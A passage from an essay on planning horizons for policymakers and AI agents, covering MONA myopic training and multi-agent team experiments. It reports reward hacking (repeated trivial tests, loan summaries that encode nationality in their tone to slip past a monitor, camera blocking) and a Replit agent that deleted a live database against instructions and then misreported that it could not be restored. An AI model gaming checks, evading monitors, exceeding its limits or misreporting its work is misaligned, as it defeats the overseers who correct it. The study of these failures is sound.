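With good forecasts, slow batteries needed much longer horizons than fast ones, because they have to start charging long before a price peak. With bad forecasts, looking that far ahead no longer helped, and the best horizon was the same for the 24-hour battery as for the one-hour battery. Small differences between neighbouring figures mean little, because horizons slightly shorter or longer than the best one often earned almost the same profit.

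With perfect forecasts, by contrast, profit rises with the horizon and then levels off, so a horizon that is too long only wastes computing time. When forecasts are imperfect, it can also reduce revenue. In one price series with smaller swings, a four-hour battery lost up to 30% of its revenue when its planning horizon was longer than the best one, even with forecasts about as good as those in the day-ahead market. Errors do more damage when swings are small because even a modest error can make the forecast wrong about whether the price will rise or fall.

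### Accurate next steps and failed long plans

Designers cannot always choose the lookahead by measuring how well a model predicts the next step. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a case where this fails. The task was to move a dot through two rooms joined by a door, using a world model called LeWorldModel. Singh compared three trained versions of the model on goals that a recorded dot had reached 25 or 100 frames later. A prediction error of 1 means that the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves.

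| Error in predicting one step | Near goals reached | Far goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

The versions with better one-step predictions succeeded more often on near goals. On far goals, the least accurate version did best by far. After 50 steps, the other two were on average further from the goal than a dot moving at random. They had overshot it, so extra time did not help them much.

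Singh suggests that the accurate models produced sharper differences between plans, which led the planner to choose almost the largest moves available. The planner scored a plan by where it ended, so nothing discouraged it from moving too fast on the way. Singh did not test this explanation, and the models' inputs may explain the result instead, since the two accurate models received three past frames and the third received only one. With only three models, each trained once, the study cannot show which explanation is right. In the same study, a 39-point difference between two kinds of goal shrank to 13 points when Singh corrected how the planner's actions reached the model, and disappeared with a different trained model.

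The result doesn't contradict Jiang's bound, which assumes that the planner finds the best plan according to its model and knows the true rewards. This planner used distance to the goal instead of the true reward. That score may have been the problem, as in the robot-arm experiments by Alrasheed and colleagues, where useful first moves led away from the target. Designers therefore need to test the model and the scoring rule together, looking as far ahead as the planner will in use.

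### Replanning with a terminal value

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can still account for what comes later by adding a terminal value, an estimate of how good the plan's last state is for the long run. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) use one in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* to keep a simulated robot safe without stopping it from reaching its goal.

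A neural network proposes each action. Before the robot carries it out, a program simulates the next state and checks whether a simple backup rule, such as braking, could still bring the robot to a safe stop from there. If so, the robot takes the proposed action. If not, ordinary model predictive shielding switches the robot to the backup rule, which often leaves it stopped in front of an obstacle.

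In the dynamic version, a planner looks for a way around. It searches five-step plans and picks the one with the highest value of

*r*₀ + γ·*r*₁ + … + γ⁴·*r*₄ + γ⁵·*Q*,

where *Q* is the network's learned estimate of all the reward still to come after the fifth step. It rejects any plan that passes through a state from which the backup rule could not reach safety. The robot takes the first step of the plan and then replans.

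In one example, the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. The two routes score about the same over five steps, but the right one has a puddle further on, and driving through it would lower the robot's total reward. The planner chooses the left route because *Q* is lower on the right.

The terminal value can account for most of a plan's score. If a planner looks five steps ahead, with γ at 0.99 and equal rewards at every step, 95% of the discounted total comes after the fifth step. This planner has a lookahead of five steps, a commitment period of one and a valuation horizon of about 100. The yearly rule for duck hunting similarly sets one season at a time but includes the value of later harvests from the ducks that remain.

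On eight tasks with moving obstacles, the robot needed the shield about 25 times per attempt with the dynamic version and 124 times with the ordinary one. On one of the hardest tasks, the dynamic version scored 13.0 on average and the ordinary one scored −0.9. The comparison is between planning and braking, so it does not isolate the effect of *Q*.

### When the terminal value is missing or wrong

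Without *Q*, the robot would be indifferent between the two routes and might well drive into the puddle. The battery program in the Estonian study had no terminal value, so its plans treated any charge left at the end as worthless. This gives a planner with a short horizon a reason to sell too early.

Suppose a full battery holds 10 MWh. The price is €60 per MWh for the next few hours and €150 at the evening peak. The planner replans every hour and looks only three hours ahead, so its plan doesn't yet include the peak.

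| Value the planner gives to stored electricity | What it does | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sells at once for €60 | €600 |
| €100 per MWh | Waits, then sells at the peak | €1,500 |
| €200 per MWh | Never sells | €0 |

A terminal value can be approximate. Here, anything between €60 and €150 would produce the right choice. But a value that is too high makes the planner do worse than having none, and replanning does not help because each new plan contains the same mistake. For example, a battery program with a terminal value of €200 will keep postponing the sale because the price never gets that high.

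Banerjee and colleagues saw a milder version of this early in training, when the network's estimates were still poor. The robot had to pass through gaps in two rotating walls to reach a goal at the centre. In one attempt it spent a long time trying to get through the second gap, then retreated and got stuck before finally getting through. The planner's choices improved as training improved *Q*.

If the model is perfect but *Q* is off by up to *e* in either direction, a planner that looks *n* steps ahead can lose up to 2γⁿ·*e* on a single decision. Because it replans at every step, it can repeat the mistake, and the losses can total as much as 2γⁿ·*e*/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and *e* = 0.1, that total is about 19 for a lookahead of five steps and 12 for fifty. Looking further ahead therefore reduces the loss from a bad terminal value slowly, and it makes the planner depend more on its model.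 Each extra step replaces part of the terminal estimate with a prediction from the model, so it helps only if the prediction is more accurate than the part it replaces. Banerjee and colleagues found that once training had settled, a planner with a shorter lookahead did as well as one with a longer lookahead, although planning a single step did not work.

### What the choice of horizon leaves unsolved

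All these experiments measure how well a planner does by a given objective. The battery study counts trading revenue but not wear, which real operators may reduce by limiting how often a battery charges and discharges each day. A program without such a limit could choose the most profitable horizon and still wear the battery out, and a shorter horizon would not reliably prevent this. The terminal value also omits any harm that the reward omits, because *Q* estimates future reward.

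Most of the results also concern errors that average out. Jiang's bound assumes that the model is wrong only because the agent has seen too little, so the bound's second term vanishes with enough data. The forecast errors in the battery study were as likely to be too high as too low. Banerjee's safety guarantee even requires a perfect model of a world without chance events.

Systematic errors behave differently. In some of Singh's training runs, the program gave the model only one of every five actions the dot took. The movement implied by that one action was typically wrong by about twice the distance the dot moved. In one of these runs, the model's error hardly changed over nine more passes through the data. When Singh supplied all five actions and corrected how the program scaled its inputs, the error fell by a factor of 36.

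A small model error that more data cannot remove is enough to undermine a long plan. If data can never reduce the square root in Jiang's bound below 0.005, the bound's second term stays at about 0.9 when γ is 0.9, but at about 99 when γ is 0.99, which is almost the largest possible loss. A designer who lengthens the horizon because the agent has collected more data could then make the agent's plans worse. A common alternative to a shorter horizon is to penalise actions whose predicted effects are uncertain, but this does not solve the problem if the model is wrong and its uncertainty estimate is low.

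## AI agents rewarded for one step at a time

Designers could account for harms that a planner's rewards leave out by having an overseer judge each action's long-term promise and training the agent to maximize only the reward for its current action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They trained their agents with reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for everything the agent earns later in the task. The agent can therefore learn useful plans, but it can also learn to weaken a check in one step and exploit the weakness in a later one.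 They call this multi-step reward hacking.

Under MONA, training favours the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects.

In the earlier duck-hunting example, a manager who counted only the current year never tried the long season. Suppose an overseer gives each option approval equal to its expected harvest over the next nine years, which is 9.0 million ducks for the ordinary season and 10.35 million for the long one. An agent that counts only this year's harvest and approval then compares totals of 10.0 million and 11.25 million, and it tries the long season. The agent still looks only one year ahead, and the later harvests affect its choice through the overseer's approval.

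### Three tests

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. These invented scores show the incentive to write tests that leave out part of the problem.

| First step | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Total |
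|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| One easy test, repeated ten times | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Ordinary training is based on the totals, which favour the easy test. Under MONA, both options score 0.09, so the agent gains nothing by making its tests easier.

The real agents behaved much like this. When the problem was to sort a list, the ordinary agent learned to write the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set that neither agent had seen. Both agents received the same feedback at each step, so the difference came from how many earlier steps training credited for each reward. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the model was already good at such problems and the researchers had to tell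 it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

In the second test, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time and their cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

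The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 and almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then to base its decision on that tone. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its performance.

In the third test, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with two. Here the researchers could vary how many steps of reward the agent counted, and longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, a longer horizon was still safe.

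In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the contrast using the data the DeepMind team had released, then replaced the ideal overseer with one that had to learn what to approve.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

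The last row comes from a pilot run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of safety. The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% may be due to the worse overseer, the shorter training or both.

### What the method gives up

MONA discourages plans that the overseer cannot understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move now known as Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Ordinary training could reinforce the move because it helped to win the game, but an overseer would probably have given it little approval.

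MONA does not limit the agent to copying people. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval for each action accurately reflects how well an expert would do from the resulting state, the ideal MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But they expect ordinary training to score higher on the measured reward, and they do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes developers can usually detect and fix.

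MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Agents still have a reason to mislead the overseer about their current action. Designers therefore need to make each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it cannot do unacceptable harm on its own.

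The overseer must not base approval on an action's results. In one version of the loan test, the researchers scored each summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent learned to write summaries that swayed the copy, and nationality again affected the decisions.

This restriction conflicts with how short-horizon policymakers learn. Lindblom's official and the duck managers both act, see what happens and adjust, but a MONA overseer has to judge an action before seeing its results. Developers can study results separately and correct the overseer's beliefs, but if they raise approval for whatever produced good measurements, they gradually recreate ordinary training.

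Some critics doubt that moving foresight from the agent to the overseer solves much. To train a capable agent, the overseer has to know which actions lead to good results, and the agent learns any mistakes in that knowledge. The best reply is that ordinary training searches for plans that exploit mistakes in the reward, while a MONA agent gains nothing from an exploit that raises the reward only in later steps. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that a model may learn to plan ahead even if its training rewards only single steps.

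### The overseer as a watchdog

A MONA agent can neglect the future because its overseer considers it, much as Lindblom's official could neglect small savers because the savings banks would complain. But Lindblom relied on many watchdogs, who had their own reasons to object and could do so after the harm appeared, while MONA relies on an overseer who must foresee the harm while the agent is being trained. Once the agent is in use, nobody has to approve its actions unless its operator arranges it.

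Developers might use other agents as watchdogs. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents look after a shared concern for safety. They did not train these agents with MONA, so the results are about watchdogs rather than one-step rewards. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers that all ran the same model.

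The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

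| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | About −5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About −1 point |

Team members were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they noticed it. Across the models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the gap fell to about 4 points. Teams also did worse on a second task, recommending news articles, but checking explained less of the gap. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, so a model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on the other.

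Asking more agents to watch for safety problems did not reliably help. The researchers had programmers review one another's work, gave the reviewers safety instructions, and told every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system. The best results came from naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements. The written requirements alone made the programs somewhat more cautious but did not increase testing.

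These results fit Lindblom's argument better than they first appear to. His savings banks had money at stake, so they paid attention without being told. The eight programmers had their own modules to finish, and no one was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole until the manager appointed a lead. Lustick's point about power also applies, because the lead could repair a fault as well as report it. The study covered only Anthropic's Claude models.

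### Separate agents and a shared budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people, which is closer to the 51 towns that each issue a wetland permit. In one experiment, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight. The agents shared a computing budget too small for all the jobs. The table shows how much of the best possible value the agents achieved.

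| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams scored lower, and the drop largely matched how much of the budget they spent on jobs that never finished. Each job may have been worth starting from its owner's point of view, so this resembles the tyranny of small decisions. But the teams also suffered from inaction. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of four did something, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen.

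Teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent once they had a lead agent that was told to rank jobs by value. But when four agents had to get software changes through a shared queue before a deadline, Opus 5 teams that knew the priority order did about as well without a lead as with one.

The budget lasted one night, so this experiment provides little evidence about damage that builds up over years. GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, is a closer match because its language-model agents shared resources such as a stock of fish. Most of the models available then fished the stock to collapse, but current models are far more capable. Paliskara and colleagues add that such studies measure the payoff in a game, not a result for a real user.

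### Learning by experiment

AI agents can already choose experiments well when feedback is quick. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems. Each model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95% range 1.15 to 4.37).

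Scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes and involved little noise, which is better feedback than a cod manager gets. When the researchers withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts had access to the rule when they worked.

The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. One leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, as Popper advised. These habits do little harm when noise is low. But an agent with these habits,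 managing a river where fish numbers vary by 30% a year, would credit its policy with changes caused by the weather.

All these agents worked towards a final score. An agent rewarded for one step at a time, like the short-sighted duck manager, would experiment only if doing so happened to increase its immediate reward, unless the overseer approved of the experiment.

### Actions that agents cannot take back

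Paliskara and colleagues also tested teams of personal assistants that arranged a shared food order or booking for their users. One user in each group had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. Before the team placed its order, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing it (94–99% of cases), but that agent had received it in time in only 47–67% of cases. Teams honoured the request much less often when the agent had not received it in time.

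The researchers then reran the failures of two models with different safeguards.

| Safeguard | Opus 5 honoured the request | Sonnet 5 honoured the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody may check out with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

A check just before the commitment helped, but a lead made almost no difference. The check does not require the agent to understand that a purchase is final, because the platform stops the agent either way.

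Agents can misjudge reversibility in both directions. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database despite his instructions to change nothing. The agent then wrote that he could not restore the data, but he could. One incident does not show how often this happens, and the food-order experiment measured whether agents had read their messages, not whether they recognised an irreversible step. Relying on agents to notice irreversible steps without help would be unwise, especially if their reward ends before the loss matters.

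### The human record, condition by condition

Short-horizon policymaking has worked best under five conditions. AI agents meet some of them more easily than human policymakers do.

| Condition | An AI agent's position |
|---|---|
| Fast feedback | Better in software, no better where nature or society sets the pace |
| Reversible steps | Better where operators keep backups, otherwise unknown |
| Honest monitoring | Worse when the agent supplies the evidence about itself |
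| No threshold nearby | Unknown |
| Someone who counts the total | Worse for separate agents, but easier to put right |

**Fast feedback.** A programming agent can test a change in seconds, but an agent managing cod would still have to wait about seven years for young fish to breed. Acting faster than effects appear could even do harm. If an agent acts every minute and the effects take a day to show, the delay is 1,440 rounds. By the formula given earlier for delayed corrections, the agent would have to correct less than about 0.11% of the gap each time to avoid growing swings, unless it kept track of corrections that had not yet taken effect.

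Fast agents are also harder for people to oversee. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs a minute to judge each one, an hour of the agent's work takes almost 17 hours to review. The overseer can take as long as necessary during training, but once the agent is in use, operators have to choose between checking only some actions, passing the checking to another AI system, and slowing the agent down.

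An operator can often undo an AI agent's changes to a program by restoring an earlier version, but a fishery manager cannot restore a stock of fish this way. Restoring the program also does not undo the agent's other actions, such as sending an email, spending money or publishing private data. Operators can list many such actions in advance and require approval for them, but they cannot anticipate every action that looks harmless and later proves hard to undo.

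Agents lack the career worries that stopped many policy experiments, but training can give them a similar motive to avoid honest monitoring. The agent that wrote easy tests for its own code acted much like Chinese officials who placed policy trials in rich counties. In the shared-order experiment, an AI judge flagged unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' attempts, though the researchers did not check its labels against human judgements.

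Developers can, however, inspect an agent in ways they cannot inspect an official. The DeepMind team exposed the biased loan decisions by changing the nationality in an application and running it again. The same test may not work on a human loan officer, who might remember the first application.

Nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds are. Farquhar and colleagues worry about agents that become too widespread to correct, or that resist correction. Past that point, developers may no longer be able to repair a fault after they notice it. As in the polluted lake, a series of small steps with good results would not show how close the threshold was. Training for one step removes one reason for an agent to steer towards the threshold, but the agent could still cross it by accident.

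Software can record every action of every agent, so keeping a running total is easy. But an overseer who judged each action separately would still approve all 51 wetland permits, so the overseer would also need to check the total against a limit. None of MONA's three tests included a harm that builds up over many acceptable steps, so they do not show whether the method would prevent one.

Identical copies make several of these conditions harder to meet. A small step by one agent becomes a large one if 10,000 copies take it on the same day. Copies are also poor at catching one another's mistakes. If nine independent reviewers each miss a fault 20% of the time, all nine will miss it about once in two million cases, but if they are copies that make exactly the same mistakes, all nine will miss it 20% of the time. Bendor's argument for many minds depends on the minds being different or independent.

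Even a trivial difference between copies of an agent can help them coordinate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), a group of nine agents could complete all eight jobs only if at least six chose option A and at least two chose option B. The researchers gave the agents in each group either the same number or nine different numbers. In one comparison, about as many agents chose A with different numbers (158 of 216) as with the same number (160). But with different numbers, the choices within groups were mixed enough for nine of the 24 groups to complete all eight jobs.

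Developers can test a new instruction by giving it to half the copies of an agent and comparing them with the other half. The unchanged copies serve as a control group, which the Grand Canyon lacks. Developers can also correct every copy at once, but a bad correction would then affect them all.

### How strong is the case for short-horizon agents?

The best argument for rewarding agents one step at a time holds even if they predict well. As agents become more capable, they will find plans that people cannot evaluate, and some of those plans will earn high rewards by deceiving whoever measures the results. Training for one step at a time removes the reward for setting up such a plan, even if the overseer would never have detected it. Incrementalism offers no equivalent protection, because Lindblom's official has to notice a harm before he can correct it. Training this way may reduce performance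 only slightly in work that people already understand, such as processing loans or writing ordinary software, where an overseer can recognise a useful step.

The strongest argument against agents rewarded for one step at a time is that they rely on someone else to plan competently for the future, and history gives little reason to assume that anyone will. In 1989 Canada's fisheries minister allowed almost twice the cod catch that the scientists' assessment implied. An agent trained to please an overseer with those priorities would have recommended a similar quota, and it would have had no goal of its own for the state of the stock in 1992. An agent with a longer horizon might have objected, but if its goal was badly chosen, it might also have bypassed the minister.

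Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer agents that earn more measured reward, which will usually be those with longer horizons. One-step training therefore looks most useful where success is hard to measure, a single step can do little harm, and the overseer understands the work. It looks least useful for fisheries, the climate and other shared resources, where harm accumulates over many approved steps.
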